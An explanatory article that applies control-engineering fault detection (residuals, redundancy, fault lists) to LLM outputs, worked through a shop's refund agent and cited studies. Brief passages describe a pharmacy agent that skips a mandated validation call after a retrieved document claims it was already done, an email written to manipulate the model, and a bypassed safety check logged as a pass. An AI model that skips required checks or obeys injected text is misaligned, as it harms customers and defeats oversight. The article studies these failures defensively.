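# Treating language model outputs as fallible sensors: fault detection before an action is taken

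## How engineers detect faulty sensors, and how a model output resembles a sensor reading

Fault detection is the part of control engineering that deals with components malfunctioning while a machine is running. Control engineers build systems that hold a temperature, speed or course without a person at the controls. They assume that any sensor can fail, so they put checks between its reading and whatever acts on it. Some software developers and robotics researchers now propose the same kind of checks for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, when a model's output is about to trigger a payment, a machine command or a database change.

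### The control loop and what can go wrong in it

A factory might keep a tank of water at 60 °C. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the water's temperature. A small computer, the controller, compares the reading with 60 and works out how much heat to add, and a heater, the actuator, adds it. The water warms, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats. Caltech's teaching notes for a textbook on feedback call this loop of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control.

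If the thermometer sticks at 55 °C, the controller keeps computing that the water is five degrees too cold, even as the tank heats to boiling. Nothing inside the loop can detect the error, because the reading is the controller's only information about the water.

Engineers separate the stuck thermometer from the boiling tank. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, define a fault as an undesirable deviation from the nominal condition, and their list of causes runs from worn hardware to outside disturbances and deliberate manipulation. A failure is the loss of function that may follow: Roychoudhury and Daigle (2016), in *Model-based Diagnostics*, describe it as a condition in which the system no longer meets its functional specifications, and they note that a fault can grow into one. Fault detection has to do its work in the interval between the two.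 (Older papers often write "failure" for both.)

Suppose the factory fits three thermometers, and they read 60.1, 59.9 and 66.0. The disagreement alone shows that something is wrong, which is detection. The first two agree, so the third is probably the faulty one, and identifying it is isolation. The controller then ignores that thermometer, uses the average of the other two and calls a technician, which is recovery. With only two thermometers, reading 60 and 66, the controller could detect a fault but not isolate it, because nothing would show which reading was wrong. The sensible recovery would then be to switch off the heater and wait for a person.

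Sheikhi and colleagues add an estimation step between isolation and recovery to measure the size of the fault. In *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Chow (1980) points out that knowing which sensor has failed may be enough if a back-up is available. Without a back-up, the system must keep using the degraded sensor, so the size of the error matters. For example, a thermometer that always reads six degrees high is still usable if the system subtracts six degrees from each reading.

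### Where the checks come from

The three thermometers are an example of hardware redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same quantity. The other source of checks is analytical redundancy, which uses a known relation between different quantities to compare one with another.

The tank has such a relation, because a 20-kilowatt heater can warm 1,000 litres of water by at most about 0.3 °C a minute. If the factory's only thermometer climbs by five degrees in a minute, the reading conflicts with the physics, and engineers can detect this without a second thermometer. The difference between the reading and the value that the physics predicts is called the residual, and it stays near zero while everything works. A large residual does not identify the cause, though. The thermometer may have broken, the heater may be drawing more power than it is set to, or somebody may have poured in hot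 water.

Engineers can trust some relations between measured quantities much more than others. Chow gives the example of an aircraft's velocity and acceleration, which are related in two ways. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, which is true for every aircraft. Aerodynamic forces also relate the two, but engineers know this relation only from experiment, and it can be rather inaccurate. A check based on the first relation will raise fewer false alarms. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984) state in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* that every failure detection method uses some kind of redundancy, so its robustness depends largely on how reliable the redundancy relations are.

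*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) reports a real case from a liquid-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Operators deliberately added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, at the outlet of a heat exchanger. The diagnostic software used a set of equations for heat balance and heat transfer, each involving several sensors, and calculated a residual for each equation, the amount by which its two sides differed. About a minute after the change, five residuals moved away from zero, and that combination matched only one fault on the software's list, a fault in the altered thermocouple. The software was designed to wait until it could distinguish the residuals from measurement noise, because a quicker alarm would have been more prone to false alarms. Chow describes this trade-off between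 detection speed and accuracy as inherent in the problem.

Aircraft engineers had a practical reason to want analytical checks, which use relations that already hold between instruments and so add no weight. Thomas Cunningham of Honeywell, who directed a 1980 lecture series for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, described the drawbacks of the alternative, duplicate channels with comparators. They add weight and extra wiring, which acts as an antenna, and their biggest drawback is cost. The lectures were printed as AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980).

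By that time the field was about a decade old. *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, a later review, cites Beard's 1971 work on failure accommodation in linear systems as one of its early sources. Alan Willsky of MIT surveyed the field in November 1975. His *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* covers methods ranging from filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures to statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. In 1984, Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* divided the process into two stages, generating residuals and deciding what to do about them. A survey of fault detection in industrial processes appeared the same year.

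### The proposal to treat a model's output as a measurement

*LLMs As Sensors*, a post by a developer who writes as marcosomma, compares an LLM, which turns language into labels, rankings or structured data, to a microphone, which turns air vibration into a waveform. The post recommends treating the LLM's output "as measurement, not as law". In its example, a model estimates a speaker's age from a recording and returns a record with fixed fields for the estimate (38), the range (35 to 45) and the confidence (0.73). Ordinary code then checks whether the estimate is at least 18 and switches on the adult or the underage profile. Because the code is deterministic, the same record always leads to the same decision, and a developer can replay that decision, test the code with invented records or use the same code with a different model.

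All of that is useful, but none of it detects a wrong reading. The example code doesn't use the confidence or the range. The validation step checks only that the record has the right fields and types, so if the model estimates a 16-year-old's age as 38, the record passes and the child gets the adult profile. The post identifies where checks for wrong readings should go but doesn't supply them.

Other practitioners have arrived at much the same design. *Deterministic flow control for LLM agents*, part of Doccla's engineering guidance, recommends keeping flow control, validation and state in ordinary code and using the LLM only to interpret natural language. CTO Advisor's *Deterministic Code in the Loop* uses the slogan "The AI reasons. The code decides." *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) gives a more formal treatment, proposing an explicit decision layer between uncertain signals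 and the choice of action. One benefit it lists, which will be familiar to control engineers, is that after a failure a developer can ask whether the signal, the decision rule or the execution was at fault.

Papers that seriously call an LLM a sensor are harder to find, but *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian, 2025) treats one as a "stochastic semantic sensor". The LLM rates how dangerous each object on a construction site is, from 0 to 1, based on a sentence about the day's conditions. The system draws 16 ratings, estimates a distribution from them, and passes a summary figure to a conventional path planner, which keeps the robot farther from objects with high scores. The forklift scored 0.741 when the work zone was described as very busy. It scored 0.177 when every station was described as busy except the forklift, which was off schedule,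 and the robot's minimum distance from the obstacles fell from 7.50 to 1.58.

The readings moved in a sensible direction, but nobody had an independent figure for how dangerous the forklift was, so their accuracy is unknown. Amani and colleagues also assume that the 16 ratings are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Repeated draws from a single model can show how much its answers vary, but that variation does not reveal an error the model makes every time.

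Some evidence suggests that the division of labour helps. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews how the classical methods for noisy sensors and faulty software could apply to LLMs, beginning with a household robot that searches for objects. Its designers combined an LLM's knowledge of where people usually keep things with a standard statistical estimator, and average planning and execution time in simulation fell by 62.7% against a baseline without that knowledge. In another variant, the LLM updated the robot's estimates of object locations directly. That variant failed in three of five trials with randomly placed objects, while the variants with the estimator completed the tasks. Five trials is very few, but the comparison is the right one for the sensor idea because it tests whether an LLM works better as an input to an estimator than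 as a replacement for it.

### The objection that a model is more than a sensor

A thermometer only takes measurements, but an LLM in a working system often also picks the next step, chooses which tool to call and decides which other program should handle a request. The undated essay *LLMs as Sensors, not the Whole System* argues for the sensor view but concedes that the metaphor is incomplete on its own, because the model also takes part in routing, gating and sometimes intermediate action selection. It treats the comparison with control theory as an analogy and warns against transferring it wholesale, since industrial control dealt with bounded systems whose state variables were known.

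Samani and Atkeson list eight roles that an LLM can play: writing objectives or code, proposing candidates, guiding a search, predicting outcomes, evaluating, selecting or planning, coordinating other contributors, and issuing control commands. How to measure reliability depends on the role. For an evaluator that estimates a physical quantity, they would measure bias, repeatability and uncertainty, which are roughly the properties listed on a thermometer's data sheet. For a planner, they would measure the share of plans that are valid, which has no equivalent on a data sheet. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, treats the LLM as a component that sets the controller's parameters rather than as a sensor, and represents hallucination as an error term with an assumed bound on its size.

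The objection is correct: "the model is a sensor" does not describe LLMs in general, though it can still work as a design rule if the designer confines the model to producing a reading and gives every other job to something else. The system has to enforce that confinement, as one case in the essay shows. A pharmacy agent is instructed to call a validation tool before it dispenses anything, but it skips the call after a retrieved document states that validation already took place at intake. The log contains no suspicious entry because the skipped call left no record. When a check runs only if the model calls it, the decision to run the check is another model output, and the model is doing more than producing a reading.

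### How much evidence there is

Very little work uses this exact framing. In a November 2026 review, Samani and Atkeson call the studies on adjusting reliance on fallible LLM output "emerging but limited". A search for LLMs together with fault detection mostly turns up the reverse arrangement, in which the LLM helps diagnose or repair a physical plant. In the Argonne system, for example, equations detected the faulty thermocouple and the LLM explained the diagnosis to the operator. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), statistical monitoring or conventional machine learning detects the fault, and LLM agents then plan the recovery. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also has LLM agents propose recovery actions for process plants, but an external validator checks every proposal before it reaches any equipment.

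Most of the relevant evidence appears under other names, such as agent reliability, uncertainty estimation, guardrails or runtime monitoring. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trains lightweight monitors on the step-by-step records of healthy runs, flags runs that look different, rolls each one back to its last fact-gathering step and reruns it from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang (2026) injects ten types of fault, including slow tools, corrupted responses and misrouted delegations, into five agent applications. The resulting 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones can be used to test whether a diagnostic method identifies and locates the fault. Control engineers would call the first study fault detection and recovery, and the second fault detection and isolation.

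### The refund agent

An online shop, for example, might use an agent that reads a customer's email and the matching order record, outputs a refund amount and triggers the payment. A customer who bought two lamps at $40 each and paid $6 for delivery writes that one lamp arrived cracked. The shop's policy is to refund the price of a damaged item, so it owes her $40.

The model returns a record with fixed fields: order number, item, quantity, reason, amount and currency. The amount is the sensor reading. The record goes to the action gate, which is ordinary code that can release the payment, hold it for an employee or reject it. Only the gate has the credentials for the payment service, so the model cannot bypass it to make a payment.

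| Part of the loop | Tank | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Water temperature | Refund the shop owes |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Model reading the email and order record |
| Reading | 60.1 °C | $40.00 |
| Controller | Heating computer | Code at the action gate |
| Actuator | Heater | Payment service |
| Failure | Boiling tank | Wrong amount paid, or a refund withheld |

A wrong payment can hurt the shop or the customer. If the model outputs $80 because the email mentions two lamps, the shop overpays by $40 and has to ask the customer to send it back. If it outputs $4, the customer gets $36 too little and may not notice. If the amount is right but the order number is wrong, a stranger gets the money.

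Blocking a correct refund also does harm, though it is less dramatic. The customer has to wait and may complain or dispute the charge with her bank, and an employee spends several minutes confirming that $40 was the right amount. A gate that rejected every payment would stop all the wrong ones, but it would be useless to the shop because it would also stop all the correct ones.

The shop and the tank also differ in timing. The tank's thermometer produces a reading every second and the water heats slowly, so one bad reading does little damage, and the controller can check a minute of readings before it flags a fault. The refund agent normally produces one reading per request, and the payment goes out once.

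### What the classical methods assume

Fault detection works as well as it does on tanks and aircraft because those systems satisfy certain assumptions. Textbooks seldom discuss these assumptions at length because they are hardly in doubt for a thermometer. Four of them matter for a model's output.

1. A true value exists. The water has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and the standard equations treat each reading as that value plus some error. For the refund agent, there has to be an amount that the shop really owes.
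2. Engineers can model normal behaviour. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a detector as something that characterises the set of all healthy combinations of inputs and outputs and reacts when the system leaves that set. The description can come from physics or from data, but some description there must be.
3. Faults are few and mostly independent. Three thermometers expose one bad one only if the other two are working, or at least are not wrong in the same direction and by the same amount.
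4. The sensor does not respond to being checked. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not a second one hangs beside it. Sheikhi and colleagues do mention settings in which an adversary shapes the fault to evade the detector, which call for game theory, and they leave those outside their survey.

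## Listing the ways a model output can be wrong

Before listing faults, we have to check the first of those assumptions, that a true value exists, because an output can only be wrong relative to something. The refund amount has a true value, $40 for the cracked lamp, and so does the order number. If the agent also writes the customer an apology, it may be stiff or too long, but there is no correct apology to compare it with.

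### Outputs with a true value and outputs without one

A residual is a difference, so computing one requires a second value of the same kind and a way to subtract one from the other. Two employees could write good apologies that share almost no words, so the difference between either apology and the model's wouldn't show whether the model's was faulty. The same is true of a plan, or a judgement about whether a customer deserves a voucher.

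A written specification might require that the shop's apology name the item, give the refund amount and promise nothing else. Each requirement is then either met or not, and code or an employee can check it. An apology could meet all of them and still be rude, since a specification covers only what its author thought of.

Samani and Atkeson use a planning puzzle, rearranging blocks into a target pattern, in which many different plans are correct. No single plan is the true value, but a small program can determine whether a plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal. By that measure, 40 of 100 first attempts by GPT-4, an older model, were valid. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead of the program, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so the choice of reference matters a great deal. For text summaries, where quality is a matter of opinion, the method they describe compares a model's scores with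 human ratings across many summaries. This measures how well the model agrees with people overall but gives no residual for any one summary.

Even the refund amount can't be called an error until the shop has specified how to calculate it. Suppose the customer had used a $10 coupon on her two lamps. The policy is to refund the price of a damaged item, which could mean the $40 on the label or the $35 she paid if the coupon is split evenly between the lamps.

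### The measurement equation

Where a true value exists, engineers describe a sensor with a simple equation:

reading = true value + noise + fault

Noise is the small scatter in every healthy sensor's readings. The fault term is zero until something goes wrong. The tank's third thermometer read 66.0 in water at 60, so its fault term was about six degrees. A $46 refund on the lamp order has a fault term of $6, probably because the model added the delivery fee.

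The equation fits a model less well than a thermometer, whose noise is small enough to ignore or average away. If the shop runs the same email through the model ten times and gets $40 nine times and $80 once, the $80 result is statistical scatter, but it is also a refund that is wrong by $40. It makes more sense to count every error in a refund amount as a fault, even if it occurs at random.

The equation doesn't work for order numbers. Orders 10482 and 10483 differ by one, but they belong to different customers, and confusing them is as bad as confusing 10482 with 90482. The only useful residual for an identifier has two possible values, match or mismatch.

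A large error in a thermometer is a sign of damage, but a language model can make one while undamaged. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged models by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model. On a set of smart-home tasks, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. The undamaged model was already wrong on about a quarter of the tasks, far more than the damage added. Most entries on a model's fault list will therefore describe errors that undamaged models make.

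### The classical sensor faults and their counterparts

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on faulty smart-home sensors, separates fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from faults that leave it running but producing incorrect data. The table combines the paper's definitions with the other classical faults. In the table, x is the correct reading at a given moment.

| Fault | Faulty reading | In the tank |
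|---|---|---|
| Bias | x + b, where b is constant | Always six degrees high |
| Drift | x + d, where d grows with time since the fault began | A tenth of a degree higher each week |
| Stuck value | s, whatever x is | 55 °C all day |
| Spike | x + a sudden large change, for a short time | 90 °C for two seconds |
| High noise | x + unusually large random scatter | Jumps about by three degrees |
| Dropout | None | The cable comes loose |
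| Byzantine | Anything, possibly different for each receiver | 60 °C to the controller, 75 °C to the display |

Of the sensor faults, **bias** has the closest counterpart in model outputs. A model that always adds the $6 delivery fee makes every refund on orders with that fee $6 too high. Bias is harder to correct in a model than in a sensor, though. For a sensor with a straight-line response, *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes the reading with an offset and a gain (the factor by which the reading rises with the true value), and adjusting both corrects the whole range. A model may add the fee only when the email mentions delivery, in which case subtracting $6 from every refund would make the correct ones $6 too low.

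**Drift** in sensors is a poor match for how language models go wrong. A sensor's offset and gain change gradually, and *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* cites an observation that the change in gain often stays within a known percentage. A model's weights do not wear out, but its outputs can become wrong when the provider replaces the model behind the same name, or when the shop revises its policy and forgets to update the prompt. Both changes happen suddenly, with no known limit on how far off the readings can be.

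**A stuck value** in a model's output can be obvious or subtle. Some of the damaged models that Rubey and colleagues tested repeated a single token, a word or piece of a word, until they hit the output limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of damaged runs on one set of agent tasks, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. Any format check would catch it. A model that returns the item's full price whatever the customer asks for is harder to catch. Repeated readings reveal a stuck thermometer because real water temperature always varies a little, but a shop that sells mostly $40 lamps will see long runs of $40 refunds that are correct.

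**A spike** is a reading that differs sharply from those just before it. Water cannot warm by 30 degrees in a second, so the controller can detect a spike by comparing each reading with the last. Consecutive refunds concern different customers, so a $400 refund after a $40 one is not evidence of an error. It is more useful to compare the $400 refund with the customer's order, which came to $86.

**Dropout** corresponds to a timeout, an empty reply or a record that the gate cannot parse. Even a hardware sensor can produce some signal before it goes silent. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), for example, simulates a detached cable as a wave that quickly dies away, which resembles a reply that breaks off halfway. *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats a failed model call as a lost network packet, for which the standard response is to keep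 using the last value. That is sensible for a tank over a few seconds, but it doesn't carry over to the refund agent, which would pay one customer the previous customer's refund.

**A Byzantine fault** can occur without malice. For example, the model might enter $40 in the payment record but tell the customer that $80 is on its way. However, engineers use the term for the worst case, which an attacker can cause by choosing the error.

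### Errors that depend on meaning

A thermometer that is accurate at 60.0 °C will be nearly as accurate at 60.1 °C, so technicians can calibrate it at a few temperatures and trust it in between. A language model may answer a request correctly and then get it wrong when only the wording changes. For example, it may return $40 for "one of my two lamps arrived cracked" but $80 for "I paid for both lamps and mine arrived cracked, though my sister's is fine", even though the correct refund is $40 in both cases.

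Mathematicians call the thermometer's property Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. *Large Language Models in the Loop* lists LLMs' lack of this property as one way they differ from earlier learned controllers. Without it, average accuracy is a poor guide to the error in a particular case. If 99 refunds are exact and one is $40 too high, the average error is 40 cents, but no refund is off by that amount.

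Testing has the same limit, since Samani and Atkeson point out that tests before deployment estimate reliability only for inputs like the ones tested. A shop that tests its agent only on broken lamps learns little about how it will handle gifts, partial returns or emails in Portuguese.

### The bounded-error assumption

Control theory can handle errors that nobody can predict, provided they have a known limit. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, which appeared in September 2026, writes the model's output as an ideal value plus an error δ, and assumes that

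P(‖δ‖ > e) ≤ β(e)

The probability that the error is larger than e is at most β(e). This bound is useful because existing theory then applies. If the controller responds to an error in proportion to its size, and the rest of the loop tolerates small disturbances, the whole system stays close to where it should be. The survey presents this as a design template, not a theorem.

A shop could estimate β for refund amounts by rechecking past refunds. If employees recheck 1,000 and find 970 exact, 20 wrong by $10 or less, and 10 wrong by more than $10, then β(0) is about 0.03 and β(10) is about 0.01. For a thermometer, β would fall to almost zero within a degree or two. For the refund agent, it might hardly fall between $10 and $39, because a misread quantity makes the refund wrong by the full price of a lamp.

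The inequality excludes very little by itself. Every amount has some distribution of errors, so some β always fits, but finding it is hard. The survey acknowledges this in its discussion of open problems, calling the model's error "not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can be confident and wrong, so its probabilities do not reveal its error rate. An estimate from past emails also holds only while new emails resemble the old ones.

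Text raises a more basic difficulty, because ‖δ‖ is the size of the error and there is no agreed way to measure the size of an error in a sentence. The survey discusses agents that exchange messages in ordinary language and finds no classical analogue for "the quantization error of a sentence". Quantization error is the error from rounding a value to the nearest available step. An order number, by contrast, is either right or wrong, so its β is just the error rate, and there are no small errors for the rest of the system to absorb.

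The action gate can impose a limit that the model lacks. If the gate's code rejects every amount below zero or above the order's $86 total, the error on a refund that should be $40 cannot exceed $46. This is probably the most dependable way to satisfy the assumption for an amount. It doesn't limit errors in the order number, and the apology still has no β.

### Faults that arrive without an error message

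Errors also reach a model through the tools it calls. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents detect faults in their tools. The equivalent at the shop would be an order database that returns the wrong price, with the model as the only check on it.

Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. In each trial, software between the agent and its tools injected either no fault or one fault of four possible types. Three of the types (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error message. The fourth, silent corruption, returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent never called the affected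 tool.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The three explicit errors scored within a point of one another, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of the result. The agents would have missed 41% of wrong values and flagged 27% of correct results if they had been used to detect wrong values.

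Each model family included a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it acts, and one without that step. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both kinds recovered about equally often. These results are surprising, but they come from only three pairs of models. The gap in noticing was clear only for Qwen, at 16.6 points. The Claude result depended on the statistical method, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

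Kraishan also instructed the Claude pair to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, both within chance variation. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning had helped in an earlier experiment, but there the models judged a single output on request and had no task to continue. A test of one prompt on two models is not conclusive, but it is a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

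The percentages depend on how Kraishan defined noticing. Another model read the agent's next message and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. As a check, Kraishan coded 100 trials by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of the 92 that both had coded (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An agent that noticed a wrong value and silently worked around it counted as having missed it, so the true rate could be higher than 58.8%. Some of that 58.8% presumably came from the same tendency that led agents to complain about correct results. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and current ones may do better.

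The wrong values did little damage to the simulated services. After silent corruption, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads affects its report and not the service. The refund agent is different because the price it reads determines the payment.

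### Qantas Flight 72

Airbus's engineers had a fault list, three independent sensor units and an extensive test programme, but a fault still got past these safeguards. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down twice in cruise, less than three minutes apart. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the cause to how the flight computers processed angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if it is too high.

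Three units each supplied a value. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2, and they checked all three values against the middle one 25 times a second.

1. Unit 1 sent a false spike. The computers detected the disagreement and switched to the last good value, 2.3°, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second. The computers rejected a unit for the rest of the flight only if it disagreed for longer than that, so unit 1 stayed in use.
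3. Another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. At that moment the software accepted the current average without comparing it with the middle value and without its usual limit on sudden changes. In the simulation that reproduced the aircraft's movements, unit 1 read 50.6° and unit 2 read 2.3°, for an average of about 26°.
4. The computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

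Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout. The safety assessment had listed the dangerous outcome, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it listed was two units giving wrong values at the same time. The engineers had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them, but they had not identified the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated undetected spikes in its own analysis either.

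The 1.2-second hold was part of a fix for an earlier fault. During a test flight in December 1991, two units on the same side of an aircraft were wrong at the same time, and the software rejected the correct unit. Airbus redesigned the software to handle that fault, but the redesign made the other fault possible.

Fault lists are still useful. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours and judged the risk to be within the certification limits for an event of that severity. A shop that uses a language model for refunds has no such record to support its list, and its model may change several times a year. The spikes probably occurred because the unit's processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. A language model makes the same mistake when it puts the $86 order total, a genuine number in a valid format, in the refund field.

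### A fault table for the refund agent

Zhang's list of ten agent faults is a useful template because it records the trace each fault should leave and how hard that trace is to recognise. A slow tool leaves an obvious 15-second delay. A corrupted response looks normal unless it is compared with a clean run of the same task, and a bypassed safety check appears in the log as a pass. The best LLM tested on diagnosing these faults from a single log identified the correct type 24.8% of the time.

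The table below does the same for the $40 refund. Its frequencies are guesses based on how each fault arises, and the shop should replace them with counts from refunds that employees have checked. The table also needs a place to record errors that don't fit any row, since the Flight 72 fault would not have matched any.

| Fault | Visible sign at the gate | Likely frequency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
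| No usable record | Timeout, or a missing or invalid field | Common | Customer waits |
| Delivery fee added ($46) | Amount equals item price plus delivery | Common if the prompt is unclear | $6 lost on each such refund |
| Wrong quantity ($80) | Amount is twice the item price, which is valid if both lamps broke | Occasional | $40 overpaid |
| Order total in the refund field ($86) | Amount equals the order total, which is valid for a full return | Occasional | $46 overpaid |
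| Misplaced decimal point ($400 or $4) | $400 exceeds the order total; $4 is below the item price | Rare | $360 overpaid, or customer $36 short |
| Wrong order number | Order belongs to a different email address | Rare | A stranger gets the money |
| Same amount returned for every order | Amounts stop varying with item prices | Rare | Many wrong refunds before anyone notices |
| Prompt still has last month's policy | None in a single record | After any policy change | Every affected refund is wrong |
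| Database returns $56 as the lamp's price | None, if the gate uses the same database | Rare | $16 overpaid |
| Customer told $80, paid $40 | Message and payment record disagree | Occasional | Complaint or dispute |
| Email written to manipulate the model | Possibly none | Up to the attacker | As much as the gate will release |

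## Checking an output against something computed another way

Most of the faults in that table leave a record that looks valid, so the action gate has to compare the amount with a second value. Control engineers have a general method for this, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic for three readings of one refund.

### Deriving the residual

Suppose the shop sends the same email and order record to three models, and each returns a refund amount. Stack the three readings in a column y, and write x for the amount the shop really owes. The measurement equation becomes

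y = Cx + f + v

C is a column of three ones, because all three readings measure the same x. The columns f and v hold the fault and the noise in each reading. The gate has y but not x, so it can't calculate the faults directly. It can combine the readings so that x cancels. Multiply both sides by a matrix W:

Wy = WCx + Wf + Wv

If WC = 0, the term containing x disappears and leaves the residual:

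r = Wy = Wf + Wv

The gate can calculate Wy from the readings, and the right-hand side shows that the result depends only on faults and noise. It does not matter whether the shop owes $40 or $400. For three readings, W can have the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Each row sums to zero, so WC = 0, and the residuals are simple differences:

r1 = y1 − y2

r2 = y2 − y3

The shop owes $40 in every row below.

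| Readings | What went wrong | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 80, 40, 40 | First reading | 40 | 0 |
| 40, 80, 40 | Second reading | −40 | 40 |
| 40, 40, 80 | Third reading | 0 | −40 |
| 80, 80, 40 | First and second, by the same amount | 0 | 40 |
| 80, 80, 80 | All three, by the same amount | 0 | 0 |

A single fault produces a different pattern of residuals depending on where it occurs, so engineers use the pattern to locate the fault. The fifth row is misleading because the same residuals would appear if the shop owed $80 and only the third model were wrong. In the last row, both residuals are zero even though every reading is wrong.

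The table omits noise because every error in a refund amount counts as a fault. The tank's three thermometers read 60.1, 59.9 and 66.0, which gives residuals of 0.2 and −6.1. An engineer has to decide that the first residual is noise and the second is not.

With no unknown disturbances, the number of independent residuals equals the number of measurements minus the number of unknown state variables (Gustafsson, 2005, *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*). Three readings of one unknown therefore give two residuals, and a single reading gives none. To compute a residual for a refund amount, the gate needs information from another source, however carefully it checks the amount itself.

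In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), LLM agents had to count the records in a catalogue that matched two or three conditions. Faults in the catalogue's interface, such as ignoring one condition, made it return a wrong count with a success code. Without any check, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the faulty runs. A second LLM that judged the results and blocked suspicious ones reduced this only to 70.8%. When the same judge could also see the results of extra queries to the catalogue, the error rate fell to 6.1%.

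The recipe also works when x changes over time, provided the engineer knows how it changes. Gustafsson's example is an electric motor with one sensor for angle and one for speed, read every 0.4 seconds. The new angle should equal the old angle, plus about 0.33 times the old speed, plus a known contribution from the applied voltage. Subtracting that prediction from the new reading gives a residual in which the motor's unknown position cancels. An observer makes this comparison continuously. It keeps a running estimate of the state, predicts the next reading, and uses the difference to correct the estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer that sets the size of each correction from the expected noise. Gustafsson shows that the filter's residuals and those from W are "more or less equivalent". The refund agent has one quantity that changes in a known way, the balance still refundable on an order.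 It starts at $86 and falls to $46 after a $40 refund, so a second refund of $80 would exceed it.

### What can replace the physical model

Analytical redundancy needs only a known relation, so it can apply to a refund even though no law of physics connects the refund to a customer's email. In *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues derive such relations by eliminating the unknown variables from a system's equations, which leaves relations that a program can evaluate from known quantities. A shop has records of many such quantities, including prices, past payments and the policy, and some of these are related exactly.

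*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous systems. Software monitors treat the LLM as opaque and check its outputs against safety constraints, because nobody can verify its internal reasoning. It is a vision paper and doesn't measure how well this works, which depends on what the monitor compares the output with.

This section describes the seven available kinds of reference, roughly in order of how much a designer can trust the relation. Chow argued, for aircraft, that a more trustworthy relation causes fewer false alarms. It does not necessarily catch more faults, and a weak check can catch an error that a strong one misses.

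### Recomputing the answer from source records

The gate can look up the lamp's price, multiply it by the quantity in the model's record and subtract the result from the model's amount. For one $40 lamp, an output of $46 leaves a residual of $6, and an output of $400 leaves $360. There is no noise, so any nonzero residual comes from a fault in the output, the record or the rule.

Dubey reports the best recent figures for this method. One check recalculated each run's stated total from the results that the agent's tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor that Dubey ran on the same episodes had a much higher false alarm rate. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting those failures, so a later test on 120 runs, with the checks unchanged,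 was fairer. In that test they caught 93% of failures and again flagged none of the correct runs, of which there were 64. Many of the tasks used mock tools and had totals that a program could recalculate, and this method works best under those conditions.

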